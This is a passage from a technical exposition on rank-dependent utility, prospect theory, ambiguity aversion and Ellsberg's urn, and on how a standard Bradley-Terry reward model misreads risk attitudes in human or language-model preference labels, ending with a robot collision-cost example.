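RDU = Σ πᵢ · u(xᵢ), where πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁).

The function w never decreases, and it runs from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1, so the weights always add up to 1. In the example, the gamble must now be worth between 91 and 100. An outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability, but if w(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility.

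Rearranging the sum shows why the theory never favours a dominated option, one that is at least as likely to fall short of any given level and more likely to fall short of some:

RDU = u(xₙ) + Σ w(chance of xᵢ or better) · [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₊₁)],

where the sum runs over every outcome except the worst. A dominating lottery gives an equal or higher chance of reaching each level, and since w never decreases, its value can't be lower.

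Rank-dependent utility keeps completeness, continuity and, unlike Fishburn's theory, transitivity. It weakens only independence. Replacing a part that two lotteries share can't reverse a preference if the ranking of the outcomes stays the same. In Allais's first question, the shared 89% chance of $1 million ranks above the 1% chance of nothing. In the second question, the shared part pays nothing and ranks at the bottom, so rank-dependent utility allows the choice to change.

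### Cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman combined rank dependence with two ideas from their earlier work in a 1992 paper, *Advances in Prospect Theory*. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. The value function is

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ · (−x)^β for losses,

where λ measures loss aversion. The value of a prospect is the sum of π · v(x) over its outcomes. The weights π for gains come from cumulating probabilities from the best gain downwards, as above, and those for losses from cumulating from the worst loss upwards. Their weighting function is

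w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

with separate values of γ for gains and losses. Their median estimates, from an experiment with 25 graduate students, were α = β = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 for gains and γ = 0.69 for losses. With these numbers, a person turns down a coin flip that could lose them 100 unless it could also win them at least about 274.

In 1998, Drazen Prelec proposed an alternative, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^η), with η between 0 and 1. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues point out in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2015) that both functions have an inverted-S shape, which raises low probabilities and lowers high ones. Prelec's curve crosses the diagonal at about 37% whatever the value of η.

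For lotteries with gains only, cumulative prospect theory is a form of rank-dependent utility and weakens independence in the same way. Because the theory measures outcomes from a reference point, redescribing a gain as an avoided loss can change a choice. Using a reference point does not itself violate independence, since the outcomes in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can be changes in wealth.

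The 1992 estimates reproduce the common ratio effect. If v(3,000) is set to 1, v(4,000) is about 1.29. In the first question, the 80% chance gets a weight of 0.607, so the gamble is worth 0.78, less than the sure 3,000. In the second question, the 25% and 20% chances get weights of 0.291 and 0.261, so the gamble on 3,000 is worth 0.291, less than the 0.336 for the gamble on 4,000. Cutting the probability from 100% to 80% lowers the weight far more than cutting it from 25% to 20%, though the ratio is the same.

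The same estimates don't reproduce the pattern of choices in Allais's original two questions. The estimated weighting function allows this pattern if $5 million has between 1.05 and 1.47 times the value of $1 million, whereas expected utility doesn't allow it at any ratio. But the estimated value function, a power function with an exponent of 0.88, makes the ratio 4.12, so the model predicts that people will choose the option with a chance of $5 million in both questions. A value function that is much flatter for such large amounts would solve this.

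### How noise can imitate a violation

All the rates so far come from noisy choices, and noise alone can make the rates differ between two questions. Economists had raised this problem before McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) used it to challenge the common ratio literature in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*.

Suppose someone maximises expected utility but sometimes errs, following the Bradley-Terry rule. As before, u(0) = 0 and u(4,000) = 1, and for this person u(3,000) = 0.9. The log-odds of choosing one option over another are 20 times the difference in their expected utilities.

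1. In the first question the gap is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so the log-odds are 2 and the person takes the sure 3,000 in 88% of trials.
2. In the second question the gap is a quarter as large, so the log-odds fall to 0.5 and the person takes the 25% chance of 3,000 in 62% of trials.

The share taking the safer option falls by 26 percentage points even though the person's utilities never change. The options in the second question are closer in value, so the person makes more mistakes. If the person preferred the gamble, the errors would produce the reverse effect. Experimenters have mostly used amounts for which the sure option is popular.

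Errors like these can make a group reverse consistently, though not a single person. Suppose 60% of people are like the one above, and the other 40% are more willing to take risks, with u(3,000) = 0.6.

| | Share of group | Take the sure 3,000 | Take the 25% chance of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, u(3,000) = 0.9 | 60% | 88% | 62% |
| Bold, u(3,000) = 0.6 | 40% | 2% | 27% |
| Whole group | 100% | 54% | 48% |

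The majority switches from the safer option in the first question to the riskier one in the second, although everyone's preferences follow expected utility. The bold people are sure of their answer to the first question and almost never err on it, but many cautious people choose the riskier option by mistake in the second. Reward models usually learn from pooled comparisons of this kind, so a majority reversal in their data would not prove that any rater violates independence.

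Noise of this kind can't explain every result. If errors follow the Bradley-Terry model and the second question's probabilities are a quarter of the first's, an expected-utility maximiser picks the safer option at most 1.42 times as often in the first question as in the second, however large their errors are. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, 35% of participants took the 25% chance of 3,000, so at most about 50% should have taken the sure 3,000, but 80% did. Explaining this result with expected utility would require a different model of errors, such as one in which some people err often in the first question and rarely in the second.

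Whether noise causes the problem depends on where it enters. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, contrast errors in evaluating a whole lottery, as above, with fluctuations in the utilities of the outcomes. Suppose a person's u(3,000) is above 0.8 on 80% of days and below it on the rest. They will choose the sure 3,000 on 80% of days and the 25% chance of 3,000 equally often, because lowering the probabilities shrinks the fluctuations along with the difference in expected utility. Any reliable difference between the two rates then violates expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer this second model as the random version of expected utility. Among other defects, the first model allows people to choose dominated lotteries. Bradley-Terry applied to expected utilities is a model of the first kind.

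### Asking for amounts instead of choices

McGranaghan and colleagues tried to get around the problem by asking people to name amounts of money. In the running example, people would name the sure amount that is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and the amount that, received with probability 25%, is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. An expected-utility maximiser gives the same answer to both questions. If errors add to each answer and average out to zero, they cancel when the experimenter compares the average answers. In their online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference.

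The averages are reliable only if the errors are in the money amounts people state, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out. For example, a person with u(x) = √x who values an 80% chance of 100 has an expected utility of 8, so the correct answer is 64. If an error moves the expected utility up or down by 1 with equal probability, the person answers 49 or 81, an average of 65. In the scaled-down question, the person states the amount that makes a 25% chance of it as good as a 20% chance of 100. The 20% chance has an expected utility of 2, which the same error changes to 1 or 3, so the person answers 16 or 144, an average of 80. This expected-utility maximiser therefore appears to have a common ratio preference.

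This objection shows that the method can fail, but the bias it describes would create an effect, and the experiment found none. Errors in utility could hide a real preference only if they were much smaller in the scaled-down question, less than a quarter as large in this example. McGranaghan and colleagues also used a sign test, which checks whether one answer exceeds the other about half the time. This test avoids the problem with averages but requires the errors in the two answers to be symmetric in a particular sense.

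Their later study complicates the null result. McGranaghan and colleagues recruited 2,102 participants online and varied the probabilities across 20 combinations. Some of the options looked like these:

- $27 for sure, or a 90% chance of $35;
- $27 for sure, or a 9% chance of $35 with a 90% chance of $27;
- a 10% chance of $27, or a 9% chance of $35.

The first and third pairs form a common ratio problem, and the second and third form a common consequence problem. The gamble in the second pair gives a 90% chance of the sure amount and a 10% chance of playing the first pair's gamble. Comparing choices in the first two pairs therefore measures people's attitude to mixing a gamble with a sure amount.

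In the average valuations, the standard common ratio and common consequence effects both appeared near the classic probabilities. The common ratio preference grew as the scaling factor became smaller and vanished at the two largest factors tested. Across much of the range, however, the averages showed a modest common ratio preference, a strong reverse common consequence preference and a preference for mixtures. Paired choices, with amounts chosen so that biases from noise would roughly balance out, showed the same overall pattern.

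Cumulative prospect theory with its usual weighting function predicts both standard effects at every combination of probabilities, so it cannot produce this pattern. The other leading models in the comparison cannot produce it either. The pattern was the most common one, but it accounted for only 15% of individual observations. McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half the variation in valuations reflects real differences in preference and the rest is noise.

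### Testing for reversals in noisy choices

Echenique and Tserenjigmid would keep paired choices but require stronger evidence of a common ratio effect. They would count one only if at least half the choices favour the safer option in the first question and at most half do in the second, with the two shares not both exactly half. By this standard, 41% of the 143 designs in the 2023 review show the effect and 7% show its reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' 2024 choice data, both figures are 10%.

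They attribute part of this gap to the choice of amounts. A person who follows prospect theory reverses only if the two options in the first question are close in value. In a calculation with typical parameters, such a person reversed in 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities, or 10.5%. So a search over arbitrary combinations will mostly miss the effect, even if everyone in the population follows prospect theory.

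Their test is sound for one person with Bradley-Terry errors. For pooled data, it assumes that the group behaves like one such person, so the group of cautious and bold people above would fail it. They reply that a more permissive standard, which avoids false rejections by accepting any pattern that some mixture of error-prone expected-utility maximisers could generate, almost never detects a real violation. In simulated choices from prospect theory, the permissive standard rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 runs, compared with 9,727 for their own test.

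Repeated choices by the same person avoid the pooling problem. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students at the University of Zurich make each of 18 choices between lotteries 11 times, and recorded how long each choice took. On the pairs used to test the two effects, people chose the same lottery all 11 times in only 42% of cases.

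Response times help because people usually decide faster when one option seems much better. Suppose someone picks option x slightly more often than y, but their fastest choices are for y. A lopsided error could then make them pick x most of the time even though they prefer y. To rule this out, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues infer a preference for x only if, for every time limit t, the person chose x within t at least as often as y:

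P(x) · F(t | x) ≥ P(y) · F(t | y) for all t,

where F(t | x) is the share of the choices of x that took no longer than t. If this holds, every model in a broad class that fits the data must give x at least as high a utility as y, whatever the shape of the errors. One participant chose the riskier option in 6 of 11 trials but failed the condition, so the method drew no conclusion.

The method identified a preference in almost 90% of cases. Among people with identified preferences in both questions of a common ratio problem, 52% to 65% preferred the riskier option in the scaled-down question, depending on the amounts, but only 9% to 14% preferred it when the alternative was certain. The common consequence effect was weaker, with differences of 15 and 18 percentage points in two problems and no difference in the third.

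This is the best evidence that the common ratio effect is more than noise, at least for the amounts and probabilities tested. The effect could still shrink or reverse elsewhere. One of the common ratio problems offered a sure 16 Swiss francs or an 80% chance of 21, then multiplied both probabilities by a quarter, much like Kahneman and Tversky's problem. A dataset with one label per comparison and no timing data can't support this kind of analysis.

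### The form of the question

Even a genuine effect in paired choices may not appear when people are asked about their preferences in other ways. In *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, Schneider and Shor (2016) had people choose between common ratio options, price them, and rate how happy they would be with them. The most common choices followed Allais's pattern, but the most common prices were higher for the option with the higher average payoff, and the most common happiness ratings favoured the safer option in both pairs.

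*Ranking Versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences* reports that the common ratio effect may largely be a product of asking for pairwise choices, though other violations of expected utility persisted when people ranked several lotteries. A pattern in pairwise labels may therefore not reflect a stable attitude to risk, and a reward model fitted to rankings or ratings of the same prospects could learn a different attitude.

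Practice can also bring people's choices closer to expected utility. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) gave 308 people in the UK and Germany the same 15 sets of lotteries five times. Participants received no feedback and could decline to choose. Fewer people violated independence as the experiment went on. In the last round, 40% made choices that fit expected utility exactly, nearly twice as many as in the first. Only about a fifth did so in all five rounds.

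## How people choose when probabilities are unknown

Outside the laboratory, people rarely know the exact odds. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that when the odds are unknown, many reasonable people do not act as if they maximised expected utility under any assignment of probabilities. He regarded this behaviour as deliberate and orderly.

His best-known example is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball, and you can choose between bets that pay as follows.

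| Bet | Red drawn | Black drawn | Yellow drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg expected most people to prefer red to black, and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. Let b be the probability they give to black. Red has a probability of 1/3, so preferring red to black requires b < 1/3. Black-or-yellow has a probability of 2/3. Red-or-yellow wins unless the ball is black, so its probability is 1 − b, and preferring black-or-yellow requires 2/3 > 1 − b, or b > 1/3.

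No value of b satisfies both conditions. A different utility for money wouldn't resolve the conflict, because there are only two prizes and anyone who prefers $100 to nothing wants the better chance of winning.

The two questions differ only in what a yellow ball pays. Within each question, both bets pay the same on yellow, so it seems that yellow should not affect the choice. The statistician Leonard Savage made this an axiom, the sure-thing principle, in his 1954 theory of choice when probabilities are not given. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, point out that when the probabilities are known, Savage's axiom is equivalent to the independence axiom. Ellsberg's example is thus related to the Allais paradox, but here changing the shared payoff also changes which bet has known odds. When yellow pays too, the bet on black has known odds and the bet on red no longer does.

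### Three models of ambiguity aversion

Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, gives up the single value of b. The person holds a set 𝒬 of probability distributions and judges each prospect f by its lowest expected utility over the set:

V(f) = min Σ Q(s) · u(f(s)), taking the minimum over every Q in 𝒬,

where f(s) is what the prospect pays in state s, here the colour of the ball. Let u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, and suppose black could have any probability from 0 to 2/3. Red is worth 1/3. Black is worth 0, since there may be no black balls. Red-or-yellow is worth only 1/3, since there may be no yellow balls, while black-or-yellow is worth 2/3 whatever the mix. The person makes both of Ellsberg's choices by assuming the worst mix for each bet separately.

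This range is extreme, because someone who used it would rather bet on one known winning ball out of 90 than on black. But any range with values both below and above 1/3, such as 1/4 to 5/12, gives the same two choices.

Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, note that the size of the set of distributions reflects both how little the person knows and how cautious they are. Experience can shrink the set. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* that the distributions come to agree as evidence accumulates, so taking the minimum over them no longer makes a difference. For example, a drug that is ambiguous when new becomes merely risky once enough patients have taken it to estimate the probabilities of its effects.

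Choquet expected utility, which Schmeidler also published in 1989, keeps one number per event but doesn't require the numbers to add up. The function ν that supplies them, called a capacity, gives 0 to an impossible event and 1 to a certain one, and never gives a larger event less than a smaller event inside it. If x₁, …, xₙ are the outcomes from best to worst and Eᵢ is the event that pays xᵢ, then

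V(f) = Σ [ν(E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eᵢ) − ν(E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eᵢ₋₁)] · u(xᵢ).

This is the rank-dependent formula from the previous section, with ν in place of the weighted cumulative probability. For example, a person might give 1/4 to black, 1/4 to yellow and 2/3 to black-or-yellow. The numbers for the separate colours add up to 1/2, which is 1/6 less than the number for black-or-yellow, and this gap measures the person's reluctance to bet on either colour alone. If the separate numbers added up to more than 2/3, the formula would describe someone who likes unknown odds, which maxmin can't do.

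The smooth ambiguity model of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji (2005) lets the person have beliefs about the mix itself. Each distribution Q gets a weight μ(Q), and

V(f) = Σ μ(Q) · φ(expected utility of f under Q).

If φ is a straight line, this reduces to expected utility with a single averaged belief. If φ bends downwards, the person dislikes prospects whose expected utility varies from one possible mix to another, much as a risk-averse person dislikes variation in money. The model thereby separates what the person believes, μ, from how they feel about not knowing, φ. (How many comparisons it takes to estimate such quantities is a matter for a later section.)

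The table gives the value of each bet under the three models. The Choquet column uses the capacities above, with 1/3 for red and 7/12 for red-or-yellow. The smooth column uses φ(z) = √z and two equally likely mixes, one with no black balls and the other with no yellow balls.

| Bet | Maxmin, b from 0 to 2/3 | Choquet | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.577 |
| Black | 0 | 0.250 | 0.408 |
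| Red or yellow | 0.333 | 0.583 | 0.789 |
| Black or yellow | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.816 |

In all three columns, red ranks above black, and black-or-yellow ranks above red-or-yellow. If φ were linear, the person in the last column would be indifferent between the two options in both questions.

### What remains of independence

Independence fails because mixing prospects can remove ambiguity. For the maxmin person with the full range, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0. If a fair coin decides which of the two bets they get, their chance of winning is ½ · b + ½ · (2/3 − b) = 1/3, whatever the mix in the urn. Under independence, a mixture of two equally good prospects can't be better than either, but here mixing raises the value from 0 to 1/3.

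Bariletto and colleagues take an alternative to the independence axiom as the common core of these models. Under this alternative, if f and g are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as f. The three models differ in which parts of the independence axiom they keep.

- Maxmin keeps independence for mixing with a prospect that pays the same in every state. A constant payment can't make up for a bad draw from the urn, so it offers no hedge.
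- Choquet expected utility keeps it among prospects that rank the states in the same order. These do well and badly together, so they can't hedge each other.
- The smooth model keeps expected utility for lotteries with known odds and, separately, for bets on which mix is the true one. A curved φ breaks independence for ordinary bets on the colour of the ball, where both kinds of uncertainty are present.

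Bariletto and colleagues also describe a softer version of maxmin called variational preferences. The person considers every distribution but adds a penalty c(Q) to the expected utility under Q before taking the minimum, so that far-fetched distributions rarely determine the minimum. A penalty of zero inside 𝒬 and infinity outside it gives maxmin again.

In their standard forms, all these models reduce to expected utility when the probabilities are known. A person who followed one of them exactly would never show the Allais pattern, so describing someone who shows both patterns requires a theory that relaxes independence in two places.

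### How common the aversion is

Ellsberg reported no formal experiment, but many others have run one. *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (Sozzo, 2019) reports a test with 200 people and two urns. One urn held 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other held 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Participants chose an urn for a bet on red and again for a bet on black. The known urn was上 chosen both times by 158 people, the unknown urn both times by 26, and 16 people switched.

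The figure of 158 probably overstates the aversion, because the questionnaire had no box for indifference. Someone who thinks the unknown urn is equally likely to produce either colour is indifferent between the urns, but could tick the known urn both times and be counted as averse.

A small change removes these ties. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, put 49 white and 51 red balls in the known urn and filled the other with 100 green or yellow balls. People could bet on white, green or yellow. Whatever someone believes about the second urn, at least one of green and yellow must have a 50% chance or better, so betting on white can't maximise expected utility. Under standard instructions, 26 of 58 people (45%) bet on white.

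Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets surveyed 39 experiments and found that, on average, slightly more than half of the subjects were ambiguity-averse (cited in Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023, *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*). *Words or Numbers?* (2025) describes experiments in which people set lower reservation prices for bets on ambiguous urns than for bets on a risky one.

However, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, looked for the points at which people are indifferent between bets with known and unknown probabilities, and found that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon. Studies that test people on several problems generally find that few choose consistently, and that those who do tend to be neutral towards ambiguity. Averages also hide large differences between people, so *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) tests the theories person by person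 instead of pooling everyone's data, as a standard reward model does with its raters.

Whether people avoid or prefer ambiguity depends on what is at stake and how likely it is. Sozzo gives the example of a patient whose doctor estimates the chance of a serious disease, while some other doctors give lower estimates and some give higher ones. If the first doctor's estimate is low, the patient may prefer to rely on it, because the true chance could be further above it than below it. If the estimate is high, the patient may prefer the ambiguity, because the disagreement offers hope. Two studies of managers, one on environmental risks and one on investments, found shifts of this kind in both directions.

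For gains, the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion. If a known urn offers a 2% chance of a prize and an unknown urn offers somewhere between 0% and 10%, the unknown urn has little downside and people may well prefer it. Ellsberg's urn offers gains at middling odds, which makes it a favourable setting for finding ambiguity aversion.

Chip Heath and Amos Tversky proposed in 1991 that people will bet on vague odds in subjects where they feel knowledgeable but avoid them where they feel ignorant. If so, a nurse and a software engineer rating the same medical answers could differ in their attitude to ambiguity even if they had the same beliefs about the treatments.

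### Hedging across questions

Economists usually pay subjects according to their choices, so that the choices have real consequences. They often ask many questions and pay for one chosen at random. With ambiguous bets, this method can hide the attitude toward ambiguity that the experimenter wants to measure.

Suppose an experimenter asks both of Ellsberg's questions and flips a coin to decide which one to pay. Someone who chooses red and black-or-yellow wins with probability 1/2 · 1/3 + 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/2. Someone who chooses the two ambiguous bets, black and red-or-yellow, wins with probability 1/2 · b + 1/2 · (1 − b), where b is the unknown probability of drawing black. This is also 1/2, because b cancels. An ambiguity-averse person who treats the whole experiment as one gamble therefore has no reason to avoid the ambiguous bets. They would take both for an extra cent, and their answers would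 look like those of someone who doesn't mind ambiguity.

The hedge works only if the person takes this overall view, and the timing of the randomisation may matter too. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) notes that theorists have tied ambiguity aversion to a liking for randomisation after the uncertain event, and proposes a model in which ambiguity-averse people dislike randomisation before it.

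Kuzmics and colleagues avoided the problem by asking each person for a single choice. Their 2024 experiment openly offered some participants the hedge, following an argument Howard Raiffa made in 1961. A person can flip a fair coin, then bet on green if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. Whichever colour the ball is, the coin matches it half the time, so the chance of winning is 50%, compared with 49% for white. An ambiguity-averse person with this option should never bet on white.

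In half the conditions, people could bet only on one of the three colours. In the other half, they could also let a coin toss choose between green and yellow, with a third party tossing the coin after the draw. Some groups also watched two videos about the coin option. One described its chance of winning for each colour of ball, which is always 50%. The other described its chance of winning for each side of the coin, and once the coin has landed the odds are unknown again. The table shows how many people bet on white.

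| | Three colours only | Coin option added |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 26 of 58 (45%) | 20 of 54 (37%) |
| After both videos | 35 of 60 (58%) | 13 of 56 (23%) |

The coin option made no significant difference without the videos, but cut the bets on white by more than half among people who saw them, even though the videos added no information that affected the payoffs. Kuzmics and colleagues decided to run this comparison between the two columns after seeing the data. They conclude that many people had not fully understood the problem, and that reflection brings their choices closer to what models of ambiguity aversion predict. The 23% who still bet on white made a choice inconsistent with all three models above.

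Their 2023 experiment found many more such choices by using a task in which the hedge was less obvious. Twenty-seven people stated in advance how they would bet after seeing each possible sequence of two balls drawn, with replacement, from the unknown urn. Green-then-yellow and yellow-then-green are equally likely whatever the mix. Someone who plans to bet on green after one and yellow after the other therefore has a 50% chance of winning in these cases, which is better than betting on white after both. Yet 17 people planned to bet on white after both, and 18 in all chose plans that the standard models rule out.

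With 27 subjects, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 46% to 83%. The task was also harder than Ellsberg's, but 15 of the 17 said they would have bet on white even without the extra draws, which suggests that they saw it as nearly the same problem. Maxmin and related models may correctly describe the choices people make in Ellsberg's urn without describing how people arrive at them.

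A competing explanation attributes ambiguity aversion to how people handle compound lotteries, which unfold in stages. A 2007 study by Yoram Halevy found that the people who avoid ambiguity are largely those who also miscalculate compound lotteries with known odds. Later experiments found a much weaker link, and *Words or Numbers?* cites one from 2024 in which an intervention meant to reduce the dislike of compound lotteries left ambiguity aversion unchanged.

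### What this could mean for ratings

Suppose a rater compares two answers about back pain. One recommends an exercise that helped 60% of patients in a published trial. The other recommends a treatment whose success rate the rater can't check but estimates at between 50% and 90%. A rater with a single belief at the midpoint, 70%, prefers the treatment. A maxmin rater uses the lowest rate, 50%, and prefers the exercise. Judged by the midpoint, the maxmin rater gives up 10 percentage points of expected success to avoid the unknown odds, but the label records only that the exercise answer was better. The reward model then treats the rater's preference for known odds as value in the answer's content.

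Raters may do this, but the urn experiments support that hypothesis only by analogy. A rater might choose the exercise simply because they expect the other treatment to be worse, as with the new drug in the background section. They might also think a checkable source makes an answer more useful, in which case the reward model's higher score for that answer is correct.

A version of Ellsberg's test could tell these apart. An experimenter would offer the rater $10 if the treatment they pick works for the next patient and then, as a separate question, $10 if the treatment they pick fails. A rater who thinks the unverifiable treatment works less than 60% of the time should pick the exercise in the first question and the unverifiable treatment in the second. No single belief about the success rates would explain picking the exercise both times. Ordinary comparison data don't include anything like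 the second question. Asking the same rater both questions would also bring back the hedging problem, so it would be safer to ask them of different people.

When raters judge an agent's behaviour instead of a text, the unknown probabilities include those of the agent's next actions. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and much worse for a clumsy one. A rater who watches a clip of each road has to guess which kind of driver the car will be after training.

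Dandekar and colleagues model this with a Bradley-Terry rule in which a clip's score is

score = Σ γᵗ · A(sₜ, aₜ).

Here A(s, a) is the advantage of action a in situation s, or how much better it is than what the agent would typically do there, if the agent afterwards behaves as the rater expects. The factor γ discounts later steps. If the rater expects perfect behaviour, the formula becomes an existing regret-based model of preferences. If the rater misjudges the agent, the labels can favour an action that this agent will carry out badly.

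A simulation tested the consequences with an agent that crosses a grid with cliffs and takes a random step with some fixed probability. The raters were also simulated. When half of the agent's steps were random, labels from raters who knew this led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for labels from raters who expected a perfect agent. At 10% random steps, however, labels from raters who expected a perfect agent led to a higher return (3.11) than labels from raters with the correct belief (1.47). Among the noise levels tested, correct beliefs produced better results only at 30% and 50%.

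In the experiment with real people, participants compared 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. The car always drove legally, but in each pair it drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. Before the comparisons, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched no video. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

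Attention checks and balancing reduced the 259 participants to 46 per group, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. The result shows that raters can label identical clips differently because they expect different things of the agent. The study does not test ambiguity aversion, since a person with one firm belief about the car would react to the crash in the same way. Strong ambiguity aversion might have made the control group, which knew least about the car, more cautious than the group that saw good driving. The study found no such difference (p = 0.847), but it was too small to rule one out.

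### Language models in place of raters

Some developers now collect comparisons from language models instead of people, as in the Nash learning experiment that used PaLM 2 as the judge. These models may have their own attitudes to ambiguity. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several open models, most of them small, from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Each model could win a prize by drawing a red ball, and chose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. Most of the models chose the urn with the known ratio almost every time, far more often than people typically do.

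When the odds were known, by contrast, Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B with step-by-step reasoning chose almost exactly as someone maximising average winnings would, with little sign of probability weighting. If larger models behave like this, a language model could satisfy independence when comparing answers that state their odds, but still penalise every answer that doesn't. Replacing human raters would then remove from the data the violations of expected utility caused by probability weighting, but strengthen those caused by ambiguity aversion.

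The experiment can't establish that much, however. The two urns are equally good for anyone who considers red and black equally likely, so a model with no ambiguity aversion could choose the known urn every time if it always broke ties that way. Also, only red wins in the sample prompt. A model that expects fewer red balls than black in the unknown urn would choose the known one because it seems more likely to produce a red ball. As Grau-Moya and colleagues point out, only switching the winning colours can rule out a single biased belief. Putting 24 red balls in the known urn and asking about both colours would solve both problems.

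Tak and colleagues found that one of the models, the instruction-tuned Olmo3-7B, mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the options. It had seemed neutral because it chose each urn about half the time.

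## What a standard reward model learns from such choices

A program that assumes expected utility will still fit scores to choices that violate it. In Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio problem, 80% of people took the sure 3,000 in the first question, and 35% took the 25% chance of 3,000 in the second. If the program assumes Bradley-Terry errors and sets u(0) = 0 and u(4,000) = 1, the log-odds of the safer choice are k · [u(3,000) − 0.8] in the first question and a quarter of that in the second, where k measures how consistently people choose.

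As shown earlier, no such model can match this reversal, so maximum likelihood settles on the scores whose predictions come closest.

### What "closest" means

For each question, let ρ be its share of the data, q the rate at which people choose the first option, and q̂ the rate the model predicts. As data accumulate, the average loss approaches

Σ ρ · [H(q) + KL(q ‖ q̂)].

The entropy H(q) measures how unpredictable people's choices are and does not depend on the scores. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ q̂) is zero when the prediction q̂ equals q and grows as q̂ moves away from q. Training therefore minimises the average divergence.

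With equal numbers of answers to the two questions, the best fit predicts that 75% of people take the sure 3,000 and 57% take the 25% chance of 3,000, which gets the majority choice wrong in the second question. If the second question supplies more than eight ninths of the data, the best fit puts u(3,000) below 0.8 and gets the majority choice wrong in the first question instead. Whether the fit puts u(3,000) above or below 0.8 therefore depends on how often developers ask each question. A million more answers in the same proportions would reduce the sampling error but not change the result.

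### The cost of a collision

A navigation robot is a simpler example because the program has only one number to learn. Suppose a person considers a collision as bad as a 100-minute delay, and their utility is linear in minutes. They choose between a direct route with probability p of a collision and a safe detour that takes d minutes longer. They weight the probability by Prelec's curve from the section on known probabilities, with η set to 0.61 for illustration. A 1% chance of a collision then gets a weight of about 7.9%, a 10% chance about 19.0%, and a 50% chance about 45%.

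The person usually takes the detour if d is less than w(p) · 100. The program assumes that they take it if d is less than p times the cost, so it infers

cost = 100 · w(p) / p.

The standard reward model infers a different collision penalty at each risk level, even though the person's opinion of collisions stays the same. Choices about a 1% risk give a penalty of about 790 minutes, 7.9 times the true value. A 10% risk gives 190 minutes, 1.9 times the true value, and a 50% risk gives 90 minutes, a tenth too low.

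If every comparison involves the same probability, neither the training data nor a test on new comparisons of that kind will reveal the mistake, because the inferred penalty reproduces the person's choice rates for every length of detour. More data make the wrong answer look more certain. Suppose the change in log-odds per extra minute is fixed at its true value of 0.5, and the detours are all close to 7.9 minutes. After 100 comparisons with a 1% risk, the 95% interval for the penalty runs from about 710 to 870 minutes. After 10,000, it runs from about 782 to 798.

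The mistake appears when someone applies the model to a different probability. The table gives the longest detour, in minutes, that each model predicts the person will accept.

| Risk in the training data | Inferred cost | At a 1% risk | At a 10% risk | At a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 790 | 7.9 | 79 | 395 |
| 10% | 190 | 1.9 | 19 | 95 |
| 50% | 90 | 0.9 | 9 | 45 |
| The person's actual limit | | 7.9 | 19 | 45 |

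A robot trained on choices about 1% risks would drive more than six hours out of its way to avoid a 50% chance of a collision, a risk this person would take to save 46 minutes. A robot trained on choices about 50% risks would take a 1% risk of a collision to save one minute.

If the person compares a certain collision with a certain delay, the program correctly learns that a collision is as bad as a 100-minute delay, because w(1) = 1. But it then predicts that the person will accept a detour of at most 1 minute to avoid a 1% risk of collision, when they would accept nearly 8. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) notes that most preference learning for robots assumes expected utility in this way.

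Mixing probabilities in the training data helps less than one might hope. If the choices are all close to coin flips and the program knows how much people dislike a minute's delay, the best fit is approximately

cost = 100 · Σ ρ · p · w(p) / Σ ρ · p².

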